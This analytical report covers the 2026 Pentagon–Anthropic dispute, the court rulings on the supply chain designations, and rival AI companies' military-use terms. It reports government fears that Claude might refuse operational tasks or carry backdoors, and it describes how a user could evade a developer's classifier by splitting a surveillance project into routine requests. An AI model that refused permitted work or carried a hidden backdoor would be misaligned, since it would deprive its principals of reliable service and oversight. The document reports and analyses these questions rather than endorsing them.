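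On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* quotes a sentence requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth also rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'". The memorandum left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic could now look like a breach of the secretary's rule.

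Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

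Amodei called these threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. They do conflict if the risk is sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army. But if the risk is that Claude will refuse a task, they conflict much less, because the Pentagon could sensibly want either Claude without the restrictions or no Claude at all.

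Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He argued against surveillance because the government is free to buy Americans' data. He didn't object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he thought current models were too unreliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving them.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military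 could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies began to cut off Claude that day.

The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed determinations under both section 3252 and FASCSA on 3 March, and Anthropic received letters about them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

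### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, which were mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. He called the story that it did "fake". He said the Pentagon was making a "simple, common-sense request" to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and argued that if Anthropic refused, it could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. He also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

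If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two exceptions would have barely restricted it in practice. It therefore seems to have cared more about who would set the limits than about the uses themselves. Who sets the limits matters well beyond this contract.

Michael gave more detailed reasons in his memorandum, some of them technical. He wrote that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

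His other reasons concerned Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He accused it of using the negotiations for publicity and of growing more hostile through the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly allowed it.

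Michael later told the court that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, his worry is reasonable, because a commander shouldn't have to call a supplier during an emergency to find out whether a tool is available. But Anthropic would have been offering a way around its restrictions, and the Pentagon could have asked for a better procedure.

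The two sides also disagree about the military operation. Michael says that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in it. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and he has said that it never objected to particular operations. But Steptoe reports that the government presented evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use.

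The complaint about publicity is the weakest of Michael's reasons. Criticism in a newspaper doesn't make software less reliable, and this part of the memorandum later helped Anthropic in court.

In November, Michael described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC that Anthropic prohibited using its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). If so, many defence contractors could hardly use Claude at all. This doesn't match Lin's finding that Anthropic had offered to give up everything except the two restrictions, unless Michael meant the company's terms for other customers.

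### Why the ban threatened more than the contract

Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was to run for two years and was worth at most $200 million. That is an average of up to $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion annualised revenue Anthropic reported in February 2026.

The ban on contractors was much more dangerous. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made every company choose between the US military and Anthropic. Amazon and Google, for example, sell computing power to Anthropic and services to the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to issue such an order, but a contractor reading his post on 27 February couldn't count on that.

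Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It estimated the loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

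Anthropic made these estimates while asking a judge for help. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in April and June. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so the growth does suggest that Anthropic could withstand the narrower ban. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, after losing its challenge to that designation, a CNBC interviewer put its value at almost $2 trillion.

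A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to find out. It could also have relied on government work for a much larger share of its sales and had less money for lawyers.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had set different routes for challenging the two designations. The company challenged the section 3252 designation, together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in Lin's court in San Francisco. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to FASCSA exclusions go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

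On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three measures before her. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August without a trial because she found no material dispute over the facts. Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To succeed, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

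She had direct evidence of the motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the post announcing the company's punishment, and Michael had treated its statements to the press as a reason to raise its risk level. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly.

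Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern. Second, the government had said in another filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have been banned even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal could hardly be the whole explanation.

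The government's other actions made its fear of sabotage harder to believe. Lin pointed to Hegseth's threat to compel supply, Michael's friendly email, and the White House's talks with Anthropic in April about Mythos, the company's new model for finding security flaws. She concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had aimed that law at adversaries who secretly tamper with systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested every new model before use. Michael had warned on 17 March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but by 24 March he was relying only on the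 risk from future updates.

The Pentagon had broken its own procedures as well. Lin found nothing in its records to show that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The company had received no advance notice of the designation's factual basis and no chance to correct it, which violated its right to due process.

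Lin ruled against Anthropic in part, rejecting its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruling for some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to a single company against judicial interference with how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war with Iran.

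The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same definition showed that Congress meant only people with bad motives. Katsas disagreed because he read FASCSA as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its reasons.

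The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Katsas relied on past refusals and on the dispute over the overseas operation. He also found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a fair chance to respond.

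The evidence about Claude's behaviour was weaker than this may suggest. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

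A smaller but real risk remains that a future version of Claude might refuse an urgent task that the Pentagon's tests hadn't covered. The same could happen with any model trained to refuse some requests, which includes all the leading commercial ones.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that FASCSA, like section 3252, required malicious intent. She thought Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

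Henderson's warning seems justified. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough, but the majority deferred heavily to him, reading ambiguity in the law in his favour because national security was at stake. A developer that builds its restrictions into a model now has to consider that an agency may treat them as grounds for exclusion, even if the developer has fully disclosed them.

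### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different laws and are consistent on what each law means, so the government could lose under one and win under the other. The D.C. Circuit accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none, but it held that FASCSA requires no such motive.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the criticism was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term. The rulings differ partly because Lin was also judging two angry social media posts and a ban on all commercial dealings, which went far beyond any contract, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the FASCSA exclusion. Still, Hegseth made both designations on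 the same day in the same dispute, and the judges drew different conclusions about why, with neither court bound to follow the other.

In practice, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more to defence contractors, because one valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

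The exact reach of the FASCSA exclusion remains uncertain. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors must keep Claude out of some systems even when they weren't using it for government work. Steptoe thinks such a requirement may exceed the Pentagon's powers.

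Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process. In August, the court held that the government should have notified Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company.

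Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank allied with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

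## Which companies dropped, reworded or kept their restrictions

Anthropic kept two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Most of its rivals had loosened their own rules on military work before Hegseth demanded that every supplier allow "any lawful use". Some of the rivals that signed classified deals in 2026 conceded more than others.

| Company and date | Rule before | Rule afterwards | What pulled on the company | Who pushed back |
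|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No published ban on weapons work | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | A Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | About 4,000 employees |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No developing weapons or harming people | Defence work it wanted to do | Outside critics |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of Llama | An exception for US defence and its contractors | Demand from US agencies, rivalry with China | Outside critics |
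| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 pledge | General promises of oversight, testing and respect for law | Global competition, by its own account | Human rights groups |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | No mass surveillance of civilians | The same rule, enforced against an Israeli unit | A military customer | Journalists, staff |
| OpenAI, February to March 2026 | No weapons development | All lawful purposes, with qualified limits | A classified Pentagon contract | Customers, lawyers, staff |
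| Google, April 2026 | The general promises of 2025 | Any lawful government purpose, with no veto | A contract like those its rivals had signed | More than 600 employees |

### The early bans on military work

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google abandoned the project and published AI Principles that ruled out technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. It kept that pledge for almost seven years, but now supplies AI for classified military work.

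OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. Anyone could see whether a deal with an army broke the old rule, but whether it broke the new one depended on how the army used the model, which outsiders seldom know.

Eighteen months later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Intercept, a news site, later sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to brief the military on their models, forecast the risks of future ones and run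 simulated exercises with officials, and the Pentagon would brief the companies on its missions and plans.

All four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the firm red lines Anthropic and OpenAI announced later. This seems to be fairly weak grounds for doubt, since an autonomous system may be a supply drone, and a company can adapt a model for one without letting it choose targets. But the contracts show that all four companies, including Anthropic, had already decided to work for the military. The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US commanders used Claude for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons doesn't forbid this use if people make the final decision.

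In November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban on using Llama models for military, warfare or espionage purposes. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta couldn't have stopped them, because anyone can download Llama, and a developer loses control of a model once someone has downloaded it. The ban had mainly restrained users who cared about Meta's terms, including American contractors. Meta wasn't one of the companies that made classified agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, though a contractor can run Llama without signing anything with Meta.

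### Google removes a pledge and Microsoft enforces one

In February 2025, Google deleted the pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its research laboratory Google DeepMind, gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason in a blog post he co-wrote. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Google's current principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards, and alignment with international law and human rights, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google decides whether each project has these qualities, whereas an employee could check a project against the old principles' list of things Google would not build. By December 2025 the Pentagon had put Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform for which it had also wanted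 Claude.

Google's explanation resembles the one Anthropic gave a year later for rewriting its safety framework. The argument is less convincing as a reason to drop a weapons ban, because a developer that refuses to build weapons can keep improving its models and selling them to other customers. If Google had kept the ban, it would have lost defence sales and perhaps some influence over how the military uses AI, but it was unlikely to lose its place among the leading developers.

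Microsoft is the only company in the table that cut off services to a military customer for breaking a rule. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review. In September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

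Microsoft could do this partly because it risked little. It cut off certain services to one unit and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and Israel couldn't threaten it with anything like the supply chain risk designation. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft couldn't get itself, because it had promised not to look at its customers' content. The rule did have an effect in the end, but Microsoft needed a leak to enforce it. In May 2026 the company joined the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified work.

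### What OpenAI agreed to in February 2026

OpenAI began negotiating its classified deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday, according to Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. It published some of the deal's wording the next day, 28 February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the deal "definitely rushed".

The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Most of the limits that follow have a qualifying phrase that matters more than the limit itself.

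The weapons clause forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main such rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each use of force and doesn't define "appropriate". A weapon that chose its own targets could therefore satisfy both the directive and the contract.

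The surveillance clause required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), several statutes, and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Both phrases weaken the ban. The first may not cover a programme that has some constraints, and the second appears to allow whatever the listed authorities allow.

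OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on 2 March, after a weekend in which many customers left for Claude. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially purchased personal information. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had promised that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The additions didn't change the weapons clause.

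Lawyers generally thought the new text was better than the old. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, said it was significantly better on surveillance. He was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept it just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, also thought it was an improvement, provided both sides acted in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans.

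But Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to test whether the restrictions would hold. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and he argued that "surveillance" in that act means intercepting communications, so the ban would not cover analysing legally bought records. He also found the phrase "the Department understands" oddly weak compared with saying plainly that the contract prohibits something. A lawyer consulted by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, worried that "intentionally" leaves out negligent and even reckless use, and that "applicable laws" can change.

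OpenAI responds that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today. But in the published text, only the weapons directive has a date attached. Zvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's interpretation.

OpenAI's staff also responded to the suspicion behind these readings. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works there part-time, wrote that the company meant what it said and was "not looking for loopholes", but admitted that the details would matter. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that it makes little sense to distrust the government's interpretation of OpenAI's contract while trusting the government to honour Anthropic's.

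Mulligan has a point. "Mass domestic surveillance" isn't a standard term in American law either, and a hostile lawyer could exploit its ambiguity in the same way. But a plain exclusion leaves that lawyer less room to do so, because the company can object that a use falls within the forbidden category without first showing that it is illegal.

### OpenAI's claim that its limits were safer than Anthropic's

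OpenAI based its case on practical measures as well as the wording. It said it would keep control of its safeguards and run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". It claimed that other developers had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and depended mainly on usage policies.

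Zvi disputes the contrast, relying partly on private sources. He writes that Claude Gov could refuse requests, that classifiers monitored it, and that Anthropic also had engineers on hand. But Judge Lin found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual. So if OpenAI's safeguards do block surveillance and autonomous weapons, its arrangement had a protection that Anthropic's lacked, even if Claude Gov refused other requests.

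Cloud-only deployment is a weaker protection than OpenAI suggests. The Decoder notes that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server, with no person involved. An enemy could jam the connection, which is a good reason not to build such a weapon, but it could still be built. According to Zvi, Anthropic thought the condition made no difference because this kind of work would always run in the cloud.

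How much OpenAI's safeguards protect people depends on what its models refuse to do. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it designs its commercial models not to facilitate violence, persecution or mass domestic surveillance. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon asks for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, also numbered P00003.

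OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's lawyer had first confirmed to The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, he told them to disregard this. He eventually said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one.

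The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but weak evidence that OpenAI promised one. The government blacked out the text under the same heading in the 27 February amendment. It also blacked out a whole section titled "System Oversight", which might have shown how much control OpenAI kept.

### One example under four wordings

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for several million Americans from a broker. It asks a model to work out where each person sleeps, works and worships, and write a profile of each. The example is plausible. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

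Anthropic's restriction would forbid using purchased data to build profiles of millions of people. Purchased data was Amodei's main example when he explained why he wouldn't accept a lawful-use clause, and profiling millions of people is "mass" on any reading. The exact wording that Anthropic proposed isn't public, so it is hard to say whether it would have covered profiles of a few hundred people. According to Zvi, the Pentagon was willing to compromise on other points in the last hours of negotiations but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If so, the two sides were disagreeing about something close to this example.

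OpenAI's first text probably wouldn't forbid the project. Buying and analysing the records is currently legal, so it is a lawful purpose. If the office classed the project as intelligence work, it would need a foreign intelligence purpose, but it could say it was looking for people who meet foreign agents. It could also set a deadline for deleting the profiles and argue that its monitoring was therefore not unconstrained.

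The amended text would forbid this on any ordinary reading, since it names purchased data and bans deliberate tracking. Carson's imaginary lawyer would answer that "tracking" implies persistence, and that a single search of the records doesn't persist. His example was a search for everyone who had a certain phone near a certain street in Tulsa on one day. That argument works for one such search, but it is much harder to argue that collecting a year of somebody's movements in a file under their name isn't tracking. The office might do better to rely on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and claim that it was interested only in foreigners and that the Americans' profiles were a by-product.

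A bare lawful-use clause wouldn't forbid the project at all unless Congress made it illegal.

OpenAI has since published its own definition, which would let the office do more than the amendment does. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026) oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis of data about a country's own residents. They also oppose using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them against people. The office could argue that it met these principles if it had authorisation and some limits, and did nothing harmful with the profiles. The contract would still apply, and OpenAI says its contractual restrictions are consistent with the principles.

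In the same document, OpenAI says human control of weapons means that people must make informed decisions about when to deploy a system, what kinds of target it may engage, and where and for how long it may operate. They needn't decide on "every discrete system action". Targeting work gets extra scrutiny but is not forbidden. On this reading, a drone could choose and attack targets by itself within limits a commander had set. In February, OpenAI had summarised its red line as no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and many readers surely took that to rule out such a drone.

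### Google's agreement and the eight deals of May

Google signed its own classified agreement with the Pentagon in late April, which it described as an amendment to an existing contract. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose", and its clause on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons is weaker than OpenAI's.

Bullock told The Information that the words "is not intended for, and should not be used for" have no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. They express Google's disapproval of such a use but don't make it a breach of contract. The clause therefore wouldn't stop the office with the location records, even if everyone agreed that its project was mass surveillance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't require a person between the identification of a target and the order to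 fire.

The BBC describes Google's limits as somewhat firmer, requiring human oversight and control of target selection. Both accounts are second-hand because Google hasn't published the contract. OpenAI at least published its main clauses, so critics have been able to challenge them in detail. A company that publishes nothing avoids such criticism, and it would be a pity if this led developers to prefer secrecy.

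On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which by then included xAI) and the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon's statement gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). A spokesperson admitted that some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts.

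Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, told CNBC that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and that the Pentagon's one partner hadn't wanted to work with it "in the way we wanted". Using several suppliers is sensible for a buyer, but it also weakened every supplier's position, because a company that objected to a use now had several competitors on the same networks. Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

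We don't know whether the eight accepted the same terms. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of each agreement, after requesting details in March. She asked whether the terms differed, whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

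For judging the companies, it matters most whether the Pentagon offered Anthropic the same narrower language as OpenAI. Altman said that he had asked the Pentagon to give every developer OpenAI's terms, and that Anthropic should have accepted if it received the same offer. If it did receive that offer, the two companies disagreed mainly about how far to trust the Pentagon. If OpenAI got a better offer, the Pentagon chose to refuse Anthropic a limit on purchased data that it accepted in OpenAI's amended contract.

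The companies might have got more by acting together. The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have set the same limits as Anthropic, since the Pentagon would then have had far fewer options. But Zvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. Each company therefore had to guess what the other would accept, as in the two-firm game, while the Pentagon could see both negotiations.

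### Who would notice a breach

A restriction on a classified network is only useful if someone can find out when a user breaks it and is free to act. Developers are the obvious candidates, but they may see very little of how their models are used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. At the time, Anthropic had the most experience on classified networks of any developer and the strictest published terms.

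Google may see even less of how its AI is used. Customers can run Gemini at the secret and top secret levels on an "air-gapped" version of Google's cloud, which has no connection to the public internet, so Google can't monitor it from its own offices. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was deploying its AI. The employees who petitioned Google in April had made this their central argument, writing that the only way to be sure the company wasn't involved in such harms was to refuse classified work altogether.

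OpenAI says it is in a stronger position because running its own classifiers lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The amended contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military commands. An engineer with a security clearance who sat with the office in the example might well notice what it was doing.

The classifier's task would be harder. It can recognise a request to build profiles from location data, but the records don't show who bought them, whether the people in them are Americans, or whether a court has approved the search. The office could also split the project into thousands of routine requests, or ask the model to write a program that builds the profiles on other computers. OpenAI conceded in its July principles that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". That admission is realistic, but hard to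 reconcile with the February claim of independent verification.

An engineer who saw a breach could tell OpenAI's cleared managers but not the public. OpenAI could then end the contract, which is the remedy it names. But it would lose an important customer for reasons it couldn't explain publicly, and it would know what had happened to Anthropic. Some companies would still end the contract, though that is a lot to ask of them.

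Inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can examine government uses of AI that developers can't see. OpenAI now emphasises oversight by these bodies, and in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) it announced a programme to help them acquire the expertise and tools for it. Relying on them seems a better long-term answer than relying on suppliers, since an inspector general doesn't lose revenue by reporting a breach. But inspectors need to know which limits the agency accepted, and Senator Warren was still asking to see the contracts in July.

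Human checks inside the military also have limits. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is "almost impossible" for an operator to review them meaningfully. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that Google's models select targets by themselves. But Shoker's point applies to any contract that relies on "appropriate" human judgment. An operator who approves everything on the screen would satisfy most of these clauses, and it would be hard to tell from the logs whether the operator had considered each decision or approved it out of habit.

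### What employees did, and what followed

Employees often learn about a contract before the public does, and they are costly to replace. Protesters remember Project Maven because Google withdrew after the petition and then wrote its principles. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) credits the internal opposition, probably rightly, since Google had no other obvious reason to publish a weapons ban at that time. But Google was giving up one contract, and no rival was threatening to overtake it by accepting the same work.

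When Anthropic was excluded in 2026, more than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's red lines, and a smaller number of OpenAI employees joined the appeal. OpenAI signed its deal anyway, then strengthened the surveillance clause three days later. Pressure from its staff may have contributed to the change, but customers and lawyers were also complaining, and OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

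More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed the April letter to Pichai. Google signed the agreement the same day, so it had either already decided or considered the letter only briefly. The letter had more than 700 signatures within days, but they had no visible effect.

Some of the objectors then left. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If he is right, the managers either misled their staff or changed their minds, which would explain why later reassurances didn't persuade people. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also quit over the contracts in June.

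Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed in October. Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and later resigned because she didn't want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to Israel. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

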